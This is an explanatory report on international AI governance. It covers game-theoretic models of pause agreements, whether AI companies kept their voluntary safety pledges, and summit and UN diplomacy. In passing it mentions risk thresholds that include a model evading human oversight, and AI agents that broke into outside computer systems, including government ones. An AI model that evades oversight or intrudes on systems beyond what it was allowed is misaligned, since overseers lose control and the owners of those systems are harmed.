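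*GT-HarmBench* (2026), a benchmark that tests AI models on risk scenarios drawn from game theory, sorts the cases in a similar way. It treats capability races as prisoner's dilemmas and standard-setting as coordination. But it treats the adoption of safe practices as a "stag hunt", a game in which each player prefers to cooperate as long as the others do. That seems right for practices that add little burden once everyone has adopted them, but too hopeful for a practice that delays a product by months, because a company whose competitors all accept the delay has the most to gain by skipping it.

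A single agreement often contains both kinds of problem. Governments could agree on how to test for a dangerous capability but fail to agree that anyone must withhold a model that has it. Voluntary AI governance has so far done best with shared definitions and methods, but that success is weak evidence that the same approach will work for restraint.

### What repetition adds

Governments and developers deal with one another for years, so a party tempted to break a promise has to consider what it will lose later. Suppose all ten countries take the precaution in every round and agree that if one stops, all will stop for good. A country that cheats gets 18 per round instead of 13 until the others notice, and nothing afterwards.

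The discount factor *δ* is the weight a country gives to a payoff in the next round compared with the same payoff now. If the others notice a breach after *m* rounds, keeping the promise is worth 13/(1 − *δ*) and breaking it is worth 18(1 − *δ*^*m*)/(1 − *δ*). Cooperation therefore holds when *δ*^*m* is at least 5/18. If the others notice after one round, a discount factor of 0.28 is enough, so even a very impatient government would keep its word. The factor has to be at least 0.73 if they take four rounds to notice, and about 0.90 if they take twelve.

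Verification lets less patient parties make promises that others can believe. AI developers may have little patience, because their discount factor has to allow for the chance that the contest will soon be over. If a developer thinks there is a one-in-three chance in each round that somebody will gain a decisive lead, its discount factor can't be above 0.67, however much it cares about the future. A discount factor of 0.67 is high enough for the promise to hold if others can detect cheating within three rounds, but not if they need four.

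Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, works through a more realistic case, in which a leading country and a follower six months behind it agree to pause frontier development. He gives each country a payoff of 2.5 if both pause, 1.0 if both race, and 3.2 if it advances in secret and the other doesn't respond. With these payoffs, a country has no reason to cheat if the chance of being caught in time is at least 32 percent. Monitoring can therefore be far from perfect and still deter cheating. But with a 32 percent chance of being caught, a country that cheated anyway would succeed 68 percent of the time.

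Gan's main finding is that a pause becomes harder to keep as it goes on. Both countries keep adding computing power while their models stay the same, so a secret programme could catch up faster the later it started. In his example, the follower would need 12 months to catch up at the start of the pause, 8.6 months after a year and 5.7 months after two years. The leader therefore has to detect cheating sooner and sooner, which costs more. By month 19, the monitoring costs more than the pause is worth. Halving the cost of monitoring would keep the agreement going until about month 32, while doubling it would prevent the agreement from starting.

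Gan chose these payoffs and costs for illustration, so the dates are not forecasts. The direction of the effect is more believable because it depends only on computing power continuing to grow. The temptation to break an agreement could increase even while neither side's models improved and the agreement looked stable. To last, the agreement would need monitoring that gets cheaper or faster as the technology advances.

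### A threat that hurts those who carry it out

In the repeated game, each country keeps its promise because it fears that all the others will stop cooperating if it cheats. But if one country does cheat, the other nine can either keep cooperating without it and get 11 each per round, or carry out the threat and get nothing. They would be strongly tempted to keep cooperating, and a country that foresees this has little to fear from cheating.

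Barrett argues that a threat to stop cooperating is credible only if the countries that have to carry it out wouldn't rather call it off together. Once everyone has stopped cooperating, no single country gains by starting again alone, so the punishment looks stable. But governments can renegotiate, and they would all prefer to forget the offence and start cooperating again.

A milder punishment partly solves this. Under a strategy that Barrett calls Getting Even, a country that has cheated for one round must take the precaution alone for one round before cooperation resumes. Each of the others gets 2 in that round. With four countries in all, normal cooperation would give them only 1 each, so they prefer to punish. With five countries it would give them 3 each, and with ten it would give them 13, so they would rather forgive at once. Credible threats can therefore sustain full cooperation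 among at most four countries, the same number as when they chose only once.

One reply to this is the strategy of "linear compensation" proposed in *How to cooperate in the emissions game*. A country that falls short has to do more in the next period, in proportion to its shortfall, and the others do correspondingly less. The paper proves that under certain conditions no country or group of countries would gain by departing from the strategy or renegotiating it. The strategy suits emissions because an extra tonne cut next year largely makes up for a tonne not cut this year. It is harder to apply to AI, because a developer could make up for a skipped test by running two later but couldn't make up for releasing a dangerous model.

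With only two parties, the threat to resume racing may be credible. In Gan's main example, restarting its own programme is worth 1.0 to the country that discovers cheating and waiting is worth 0.6, so it restarts. Gan also runs the model with the much higher risks of the scenario it is based on, where a race has an 80 percent chance of ending in catastrophe. With those risks, the leader would at first rather let the follower overtake it than race, so its threat does not deter cheating. The threat becomes credible only after about six months of safety research have made a race more survivable. Fear of AI is therefore an unreliable basis for an agreement, because it makes both sides want the pause but also makes them less willing to end it when the other side cheats.

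Someone also has to go first. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, the AI safety researcher Irving (2026) argues that a single developer could stop its capability research for a limited time and resume if the others didn't follow. In the ten-country example, the country that goes first loses 5 per round, and gains 13 per round if everyone follows, so a short attempt could be worthwhile even if the others are fairly unlikely to follow. Irving doubts that a seemingly safer promise, to pause only if others do, is any easier to get, because the company would have to act on ambiguous evidence about its competitors' behaviour, which companies seldom do.

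### High compliance may only show shallow promises

States mostly keep their promises, which is surprising if breaking them is so tempting. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, explain this with a story about a school board member who wants to know whether rehearsals matter. She counts the mistakes at concerts in her own district, which cut orchestra rehearsals by 75 percent, and in a neighbouring district that made no cuts. Orchestras in both districts make few mistakes, so she concludes that rehearsals are a waste of money. But her orchestras may have switched to easier music. States can likewise choose promises that are easy to keep, and they seldom spend years negotiating an agreement they expect to break.

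Downs and colleagues support this with a model of two countries that start with tariffs of 100 percent. As the agreed cut gets deeper, the gain from cheating rises faster than the gain from the treaty. The threat of two rounds of retaliation is enough to sustain a cut of 5 percent, but even the threat of retaliating forever can't sustain a cut of more than about 37 percent.

Downs and colleagues also looked at how much treaties with good compliance had required of governments. The first strategic arms agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union, in 1972, froze the number of launchers for land-based long-range missiles when the United States was building none, and it let the Soviet Union finish those it had begun. The next agreement would have allowed the number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70 percent. In world trade, by contrast, governments strengthened enforcement as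 the rules became more demanding. But Downs and colleagues admit that later arms treaties made deep cuts with little provision for enforcement, although they suspect that the political changes in the Soviet Union make those cuts look deeper than they were.

The managerial school, which attributes most breaches to unclear rules and lack of capacity, reasonably argues that retaliation is expensive, that it often hurts countries that have kept their word, and that powerful states can use it only against weaker ones. It adds that making conduct visible can by itself deter cheating, because a state expects to gain less from a breach if it thinks others will discover it.

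One of the school's favourite cases is oil pollution from ships. Tanker owners widely ignored limits on how much oil they could discharge at sea, but they complied almost perfectly with a later rule requiring separate tanks for ballast water. Inspectors can check for a separate tank much more easily than they can catch a discharge. Downs and colleagues point out that ports could also detain a ship without the right certificate, and detention cost its operator about $20,000 a day. Visibility and penalties probably both mattered, but this case doesn't show how much each contributed. It suggests that AI agreements should contain promises an outsider can check, such as giving a government institute access to a model before release, instead of promises to be careful.

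Barrett thinks both sides neglect participation. If an agreement can deter members from leaving, it can easily deter smaller breaches, because no breach harms the other members more than acting like an outsider would. If it can't, good compliance among the members is weak evidence that the agreement works. Countries may also weaken the agreement until everyone is willing to join, in which case they all free ride by promising too little.

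Downs and colleagues suggest that a small group of committed states may be able to set and enforce deeper rules than a large one, though they don't claim to know how often states must choose between depth and wide membership. Where states must choose, an agreement that changes what frontier developers do will tend to have few members.

### How much one outsider matters

In the ten-country model, each precaution helps by the same amount, however many others are taken. That may be wrong for catastrophic risks, where one careless developer could undo the efforts of the rest. To illustrate with hypothetical numbers, suppose ten frontier developers each have an independent 10 percent chance per year of causing a catastrophe, and precautions reduce each developer's chance to 1 percent.

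| Developers taking precautions | Developers not taking them | Chance of at least one catastrophe in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 65% |
| 4 | 6 | 49% |
| 9 | 1 | 18% |
| 10 | 0 | 10% |

An agreement with four members, the stable number in the earlier example, would leave the risk at about one in two. With nine members the risk is much lower, but the one outsider poses more risk than all the members combined. Partial membership is still well worth having, though less so if customers or researchers move to the outsider because it has fewer restrictions.

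The calculation also gives a reason for hope, because each developer's precautions achieve more when others take them too. The first developer to take precautions lowers the total risk by 3.5 percentage points, while the last lowers it by 8.2, because by then the others are less likely to cause a catastrophe anyway. Suppose that a catastrophe would cost each developer 100 and that the precautions cost 5. Taking precautions is then worthwhile for a developer only if at least four others do the same. Once all ten take them, none gains by stopping, so dialogue might be enough to get them there. If the precautions cost 9, no developer gains by taking them whatever the others do, even though each would be better off by about 47 if all ten did. The cost includes any business that a careful developer loses to a careless one, so fiercer competition can raise it to a level where dialogue can no longer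 solve the problem.

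## Have AI companies kept their voluntary safety promises?

The leading AI companies have mostly kept their promises to publish safety documents. But four of them have weakened or dropped a more demanding promise to stop developing a model if they could not make it safe. Other companies have a worse record, and several that signed the same pledges have published no safety framework. Almost all the evidence comes from the companies' own disclosures, so it is less reliable on what they do than on what they have written.

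### The White House commitments

Sixteen companies made the voluntary commitments that the White House first obtained in July 2023. Seven signed that month, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more signed in September, and Apple followed in July 2024. They all made the same eight promises, such as testing their models for dangerous abilities and protecting model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, which a thief could use to run the model.

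*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang et al., 2025) turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had a programme to detect insider threats. Two researchers separately answered every question for every company, using only documents the companies had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 363 of the 480 answers, and the whole team settled the rest. Vague wording caused many of the disagreements. For example, Meta got the point for "protecting children" because it works with child-safety organisations, although encryption prevents anyone from detecting child sexual exploitation on its platforms.

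The average company scored 53 percent. OpenAI came first with 83 percent and Apple last with 13 percent. The averages for the eight commitments varied even more:

| Commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
| Marking AI-generated audio and images | 92% |
| Reporting publicly on models | 64% |
| Researching risks to society | 55% |
| Sharing information about risks | 53% |
| Testing models by attacking them ("red-teaming") | 35% |
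| Using AI on society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
| Protecting model weights | 17% or 23% |

The top score is too high because companies that make no audio or image models got full credit for marking their output. The eight companies that do make such models averaged 84 percent, which is still the best result. Weight security comes last with either of its two scores, which differ because the study's text and one of its tables are inconsistent. The text lists the data company Palantir among 11 companies that got no credit for protecting weights, while the table gives Palantir full credit.

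A zero could mean that a company protects its weights poorly, that it keeps its security arrangements secret, or that it has little to protect, since some signatories develop few models of their own. A company might reasonably choose secrecy, and only one of the eight commitments was a promise to report to the public. But a government relying on the security promise cannot tell which explanation is correct.

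High scores can be misleading too. Every company published what its models can do, but doing so also advertises them. Sharing non-public information with the government has less commercial appeal, and Wang and colleagues found evidence of it only for OpenAI and Anthropic, which had agreed to let the US AI Safety Institute test their models.

### Twenty signatures and twelve frameworks

At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. The signatories included companies from China, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates, France and Canada. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) quotes the main promises. The companies would assess the risks of their models, set thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be "intolerable", and not develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks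 below those thresholds. They would also publish a safety framework explaining these measures. According to the law firm Freshfields, they were to publish the thresholds by the next summit, in France in February 2025.

About a month after that summit, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a tracker run by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, listed frameworks from 12 of the 20 signatories, including a draft from Elon Musk's company xAI. Of the other eight, IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's framework covered only AI that runs on its devices. The remaining six had published nothing: 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, Zhipu AI and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi. Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai) still had no framework in June 2026.

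A company can also publish a framework that commits it to very little. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the 12 frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8 percent for the Canadian company Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 percent. Stelling and colleagues accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field. But a company that matched the best existing framework on each criterion would score 54 percent, so inexperience can't explain the whole shortfall.

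The frameworks are especially weak on the points an outsider would want to check. Most companies write that they "may consider" major steps such as a pause, or will take them "as appropriate". Stelling and colleagues point out that wording this loose makes it hard to determine whether a company has kept its commitments. No company scored as high as 25 percent for defining how much risk it would accept, and seven of the 12 scored zero for internal audit.

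The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers more than the frameworks. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using public evidence up to 3 June 2026 and a survey that five companies answered. No company got more than a C+, and xAI, Mistral and the Chinese developer DeepSeek failed. The institute says it cannot verify companies' claims. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the institute is also an advocate that has long called for strong action on catastrophic risk. Mistral told Axios that the index penalises companies that release their models' weights, whose customers can add their own safety controls. This is a reasonable complaint about some grades, but it doesn't explain why Mistral hasn't published the framework it promised.

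### How companies rewrote the promise to pause

Anthropic's promise to pause included an exception from the start, and the company later broadened that exception. According to GovAI, the 2023 policy let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless competitor about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version, in October 2024, let it lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass one of the policy's danger thresholds without equivalent protection. Anthropic removed the promise in February 2026.

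Besides the fear of falling behind, Anthropic (2026) gave reasons from its experience with the policy. It had found that tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results weren't strong evidence that the risk was high either. A longer laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available before they finish. Anthropic added that one company might be unable to provide the protection later models would need, citing an assessment by the research organisation RAND that security against the most capable states was "currently not possible".

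According to GovAI, another of Anthropic's reasons was that the old policy discouraged it from declaring that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. Any self-imposed rule has this problem if the company that pays for the precautions also decides when they are required.

Anthropic replaced the promise with a commitment to publish a risk report every three to six months, and it kept its existing safeguards. It also publishes a list of safety goals, which it says are not "hard commitments". It moved protection against theft by states from its own commitments to a list of recommendations for the whole industry. GovAI's reviewers disliked the change at first but came to think that honesty about these limits was better than a promise Anthropic wouldn't follow in practice. They also worried that other companies would use the change as an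 excuse to weaken their own promises.

Some companies have already weakened their commitments to pause development, which would be the most costly to keep. The AI Safety Index found that Google DeepMind had effectively voided its earlier pause commitments and that Meta had retreated from its own. It also found that OpenAI's framework, last updated in April 2025, leaves room to adjust its requirements to what competitors do. Over the same period, the frameworks became more thorough in other ways. Google DeepMind's now covers manipulation and models that only its own staff use, and Meta's describes in more detail how a catastrophe might happen.

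It is debatable whether any of this broke a promise. Anthropic says it rewrote its policy before its models reached the levels that would have required the hardest safeguards, so it removed the duty to pause before the duty applied. Comparing its conduct only with the current policy would show no breach. The Seoul commitments are a better standard because no company can rewrite them alone, and the promise not to develop or deploy has no exception for a company whose competitors do less. But each company chooses its own thresholds, so it can still make the promise easier to keep.

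A promise to halt may still have had some effect. Voss (2026) reported in *AI Safety Findings Keep Losing to Product Timelines* that OpenAI paused its largest reinforcement learning training run in August 2026 after researchers gave GPT-6 Astra the highest danger rating for cyberattacks under the company's framework. The report comes from a minor news site and needs better confirmation. If the report is right, OpenAI did what its framework requires at that rating, although it might have paused without the framework.

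### What the Hiroshima reports can show

The G7's Hiroshima code of conduct had no reporting system until February 2025, when the OECD opened one. Organisations answer a standard set of questions about how they assess risks, secure their systems and handle incidents, and the OECD publishes the answers. In May 2026 it launched a simpler version to attract smaller companies. The OECD's list of reports at the end of November 2026 gives these totals by country:

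| Country | Reports in 2025 | Reports in 2026, to 30 November |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | 9 | 8 |
| United States | 7 | 7 |
| France | 0 | 10 |
| Canada | 2 | 4 |
| Germany | 2 | 1 |
| South Korea | 1 | 2 |
| Others | 4 | 3 |
| Total | 25 | 35 |

The "others" are Denmark, India, Israel and Romania in 2025, and India, Luxembourg and Romania in 2026. All of the growth came from France, as the total for other countries was 25 in both years. France chaired the G7 in 2026 and hosted the launch of the new version. Organisations in G7 countries wrote 30 of the 35 reports in 2026, and no organisation in China, Africa or Latin America has written one.

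The number of reports is also a poor measure of how many frontier AI developers take part. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI all reported in the first year, as did a preparatory school in South Korea. Meta, xAI and Mistral had submitted nothing by June 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute, although all three are based in G7 countries. When the new version was launched, OECD (2026) listed more than 50 organisations that had pledged to use it, including Mistral. By the end of November, fewer than half of them had a 2026 report on the public list. Amazon and SoftBank, which had reported in 2025, were also missing. They may still report, since the OECD accepts submissions at any time.

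The reports make it easier to compare what companies say they do. The OECD concluded from the first round that many organisations were developing more sophisticated ways to find and reduce risks, according to *OECD finds growing transparency efforts among leading AI developers*, an OECD press release reposted by EACCNY. Employees, customers and journalists can also hold a company to its public statements. But the OECD does not check the answers and says that taking part doesn't certify that an organisation follows the code, so the reports are weak evidence of compliance.

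### What would companies have done anyway?

Even perfect compliance would not show that the pledges had changed anything. Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman (2025) point out in *From Turing to Tomorrow* that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had safety frameworks before they promised in Seoul to publish them. The Seoul pledge can therefore account for at most nine of the 12 frameworks. Several of those nine appeared in the week of the Paris summit, which is hard to explain without the deadline. The pledge probably led some companies to publish a framework, or at least to publish it sooner.

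Comparing signatories with other companies seems to support this. Seven of the nine companies in the AI Safety Index had signed the Seoul commitments, and five of those seven had published a framework. The other two, DeepSeek and Alibaba, had neither signed nor published one. But nine companies are too few to show much. Even if signing made no difference, there would be a one in six chance that neither non-signatory was among the five that published.

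Among the same nine companies, nationality matches even more closely with who published a framework. All five that published belong to American groups, and the other four are Chinese or French. Nationality can't be the whole explanation, because Naver of South Korea, G42 of the United Arab Emirates and Cohere of Canada also signed and published. Companies that already planned to write a framework were more likely to sign, which would make the pledge look effective even if it had no effect.

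The White House study has the same difficulty. Companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69 percent, while those that signed in September averaged 45 percent. The first group's two extra months can hardly explain the difference, since both groups had more than 15 months before they were scored. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' business practices already fitted the commitments better.

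A more convincing study would score the same practices before and after the pledge, for signatories and for similar companies that didn't sign. Suppose the signatories' average score rose from 40 to 60 percent and the other companies' from 35 to 50. If both groups would otherwise have improved equally, the pledge would account for only 5 of the signatories' 20 points. Its effect could be larger if the other companies were copying the signatories. Such a study is becoming harder to do because California and the EU now require large developers to have safety frameworks, so a company that publishes one may just be obeying the law.

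### Common practice under competition

Anthropic counts its policy's influence on other companies as one of the policy's successes. Within a few months of the policy's publication in 2023, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks, and governments later drew on the same ideas for their laws. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* describes the protocols that 12 companies now share, which cover tests for severe risks, security, limits on deployment and accountability. *Emerging practices in frontier AI safety frameworks*, by Buhl, Bucknall and Masterson of the UK's AI safety institute (now the AI Security Institute), also uses companies' frameworks to identify good practice. Companies writing their first framework can therefore build on existing ones.

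Anthropic also says that the policy changed its own conduct. To meet its standard for models that might help someone make chemical or biological weapons, it built filters that block dangerous requests and answers, and switched on the full set of safeguards in May 2025. Some other companies have since added similar filters. Anthropic's safeguards are the best example of a pledge leading to a costly precaution, although the evidence is the company's own account, and it had other reasons to keep its product from helping terrorists.

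Critics think that such promises last only until they get in the way of business. After Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026, thezvi reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely believed it had broken its commitments, and that some now considered all such promises worthless. One of the experts behind the AI Safety Index wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Progress on transparency may be fragile too. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that developers became less transparent about their models in 2025, after improving the year before.

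Critics go too far in calling the promises "worthless", since companies published frameworks at the Paris deadline and Anthropic built filters. But Anthropic's own explanation supports much of their case. The company says it could adopt its current safeguards alone "at reasonable costs" but might not be able to adopt the next ones unless other companies did too. Companies have so far kept voluntary promises best when doing so put them at little disadvantage to competitors. Downs and colleagues, writing about treaties, would expect good compliance to reveal least under those conditions.

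In September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI responded with another voluntary promise, a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" signed with the White House. It includes independent audits and stronger internal controls, according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) welcomed it as a step towards a standard for self-regulation, though he thought it left other questions unanswered. Rubio-Licht (2026) reported in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were also discussing an industry body that would test advanced models before release.

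Independent audits could provide evidence that public documents can't. An auditor with access to a company's systems could check whether it protects its model weights, even if the company publishes nothing on the subject. But the promise to undergo these audits is also voluntary, and all six signatories are American.

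## Has voluntary dialogue between governments lasted and gone deeper?

Governments have kept talking about AI through four world summits, a change of American administration and several generations of models, but most of their promises to one another have become less demanding. There are two main exceptions. A small group of countries tests AI models together, and in September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents, though they have not said who would answer it.

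### Four summits and a missed deadline

| Summit | Who endorsed the main text | Who stayed out | What governments promised on safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | No leading AI power | To study the risks of frontier AI together |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Leaders of 10 countries and the EU; ministers of 27 countries and the EU | China | To propose thresholds for severe risk before the next summit |
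| Paris, February 2025 | About 60 countries, the EU and the African Union | United States, United Kingdom | A general aim that AI should be safe and trustworthy |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | About 90 countries and organisations | No leading AI power | To share tools and good practice voluntarily |

The governments at Bletchley kept most of their promises. They had commissioned a scientific report on the risks of advanced AI, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, and an interim edition was ready for the Seoul summit six months later. Britain and the United States set up AI safety institutes. A smaller group of governments that did not include China also agreed with leading companies that governments should help test new models before release.

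At Seoul, ministers took on the most specific safety task of the summit series. They aimed to propose, by the next summit, thresholds beyond which a model's risks would be severe. Their examples included a model that helps someone make chemical or biological weapons and one that evades human oversight. China took part in the ministers' meeting but did not sign the resulting statement.

The Paris statement contained no thresholds. The companies that signed the parallel Seoul pledge did better than the governments at meeting their deadline, because most of them published their safety frameworks by about that time.

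The United States and the United Kingdom refused to sign the Paris summit's statement for nearly opposite reasons. The Trump administration was wary of international rules of any kind, and Vice President JD Vance told the summit that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry just as it was taking off. Britain apparently wanted a more substantial text. A government spokesperson said the statement gave too little practical clarity on global governance and did not deal properly with national security.

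Both countries signed again in New Delhi, as did China, and the list of signatories was the longest so far. But Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the same summit that his government totally rejected global governance of AI. The declaration can't require much of a government that can endorse it while holding that position.

Switzerland will host the next summit in Geneva in 2027, so the series has continued despite the American refusal in Paris. The scientific report has also continued, with full editions in January 2025 and February 2026, although the United States did not back the second. The report has therefore lasted better than the promise to agree on thresholds, which lapsed at the first deadline.

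### Testing models together

The network of AI safety institutes is the most practical result of the early summits. It first met in San Francisco in November 2024 with ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China was not among them, and Kenya was the only member from outside the rich world.

The members began with joint tests. The American, British and Singaporean institutes led the first, on Meta's Llama 3.1, partly to find out how much small differences in method change a model's score. In the second, members tested two models in ten languages, including Kiswahili, Farsi and Telugu, and found that safeguards tended to be somewhat weaker outside English. In the third, in 2025, members tested AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, on fraud, leaks of sensitive information and cybersecurity.

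Dialogue is good at solving this kind of coordination problem. The language tests could also be useful to long-tail regions, few of which could have paid for such tests alone. However, the first two exercises used models whose weights anyone could download, so no developer had to give the institutes access. No release depended on the results.

Both of the leading institutes have changed their purpose, and both they and the international network have dropped the word "safety" from their names. In February 2025 Britain renamed its body the AI Security Institute and focused it on crime and national security, removing bias as a concern. In June the American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and took on the task of resisting foreign regulation that Washington considers burdensome to American companies. In December 2025 the network's members renamed it the International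 Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

The institutes' work has changed less than their new names suggest. Both still test models for abilities that would help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a biological weapon, and both still work with developers under voluntary agreements. The testing continued after a change of government in the United States, the country with the most frontier developers, which is better evidence of durability than another summit would be. It may have continued because officials could describe it as security work.

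It is less clear that the dialogue has gone deeper. Joining the network doesn't oblige a government to test anything, and it doesn't give any institute the right to access a model. If a leading developer stopped cooperating, the network could do little except test whatever the developer released to the public.

### Almost every country in Geneva

The United Nations began later and was more inclusive. Its members agreed to create a Global Dialogue on AI Governance in September 2024, set its terms in an August 2025 resolution and launched it the next month, according to Digital Watch's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance officially launched*. The General Assembly adopted the resolution, 79/325, by consensus. The resolution also created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose 40 experts assess the evidence without telling governments what to do. Both bodies deal only with non-military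 AI.

The consensus broke down within six months. In February 2026, the General Assembly appointed the Panel's members by 117 votes to two, with the United States and Paraguay voting against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. The American delegate called the Panel an overreach of the UN's mandate.

The Panel began work anyway, because the Assembly decides by majority and no single state can veto an appointment. It is therefore harder to stop than a summit declaration, which is worth little if the main powers refuse to sign. But most frontier developers are based in the country that voted against the Panel, and the Panel cannot make any of them share information.

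Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026) reports that the experts wrote their preliminary report in three months. They presented it at the Dialogue's first session, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for safe, inclusive AI benefiting all* (2026) reported from the opening that the experts warned safeguards were not keeping up with AI's capabilities.

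Attendance at the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance was very high, though the counts differ. *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), a post on the European Journal of International Law's blog, EJIL: Talk!, reports more than 4,200 participants from nearly 170 states. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* reports more than 3,000 participants, delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers. On either count, more than four-fifths of the UN's members took part. The United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* page says that every country now has a seat at the table for the first time. Countries do have these seats, but having one is only the first part of inclusion.

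The co-chairs, the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, published an 18-page summary on 8 September. They saw agreement emerging in four areas, which UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* sets out:

- AI holds great promise for development, provided that countries weigh it against the risks and build capacity as well as access.
- Gaps in computing power, data, skills and institutions still decide which countries can develop, govern and benefit from AI.
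- Governments and developers must consider human rights throughout the life of an AI system, and protect children in particular.
- No government, company or institution can govern AI alone.

Safe, secure and trustworthy AI was one of the meeting's themes, but none of the four areas includes a common test for frontier models, a threshold or a duty to report incidents. The call to protect children is the closest any of them comes to a specific safety measure.

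Even the third area may be less settled than it looks. An EJIL: Talk! review of the participants' written statements found no mention of human rights in those from Japan, Türkiye, or the Group of 77 and China, the main bloc of developing countries at the UN. The EU, Australia and Uruguay called for AI grounded in human rights law. The review describes commitments on access to the technology, which participants raised repeatedly, as more promising. It found very little in the statements about where governments should address AI as a threat to peace and security.

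The co-chairs recorded that views still differ on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms of AI governance", as quoted in *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) from the Center on International Cooperation, a research institute at New York University. These disagreements are large because they cover what the rules should be about, which problems come first and who should be in charge.

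The ambassadors of South Korea and Saint Kitts and Nevis will lead the second session in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. Their job is harder than their predecessors' because, besides running the meeting, they must hold consultations at which governments agree on "common understandings" about priorities for international AI governance. The result will feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact in September 2027.

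That will be the first real test of whether the UN track can go deeper. A common understanding needs the consent of governments that disagree, whereas the two co-chairs can write a summary on their own authority. Joris de Mooij argues in *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (Center on International Cooperation, 2026) that the inclusiveness that makes the process legitimate also makes substantive agreement harder to reach. The Dialogue will have gone deeper, and not merely continued, if the agreed text names something that a government or developer should do, such as reporting a certain kind of incident, instead of only listing topics.

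### What the two leading powers told the Security Council

AI has become a bigger subject at the UN. At the General Assembly's annual debate in September 2026, 128 of 194 speeches mentioned it, up from five in 2022, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026).

On 23 September, the same week, France used its presidency of the Security Council to hold a ministerial briefing on frontier AI. It was the Council's first meeting specifically about the safety risks of increasingly capable systems, including the loss of human control. France argued that the subject belonged there because AI gives more people access to expertise in cyberattacks, biology and chemistry.

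The United States and China responded from opposite positions. Kratsios told the Council that talks between countries must not "drift toward global governance", according to the Center on International Cooperation. The Chinese ambassador supported stronger international governance, as Xi Jinping had since the summer. In July, Xi called for shared rules and technical standards at a conference in Shanghai, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). China is also promoting a World AI Cooperation Organization.

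A government's enthusiasm for global governance is a poor guide to how careful its country's developers are. China gains influence from global rules it helps to write, and the United States, whose companies lead the field, has more to lose from them. Yet several Chinese companies missed the Seoul deadline for safety frameworks, while most of the American signatories published theirs.

The United States has attended most of the meetings described here, and Kratsios objected only to talks that lead to firmer rules. Many defenders of soft law expect voluntary dialogue to develop gradually into such rules. The United States, which has the most frontier developers under its jurisdiction, has now said publicly that it will try to prevent this.

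### The US-China incident channel

US and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI, but no second round followed. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. After the US administration changed, Brookings published a briefing paper in July 2026 for a forum on AI cooperation, titled *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026).

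Two months later the two governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI and to open a channel for AI incidents. Over the previous year, AI agents had broken into outside computer systems, including government ones. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng first discussed AI during trade talks in New York, according to China's Commerce Ministry (CCTV News, *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*, roughly "Commerce Ministry: China and the US held their first dialogue on AI").

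Presidents Trump and Xi then met in Washington. As the visit ended, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) noted in *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking* that it had produced no formal AI agreement, although American officials had announced plans for an incident line beforehand. On 26 September both governments confirmed the channel in separate statements, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026).

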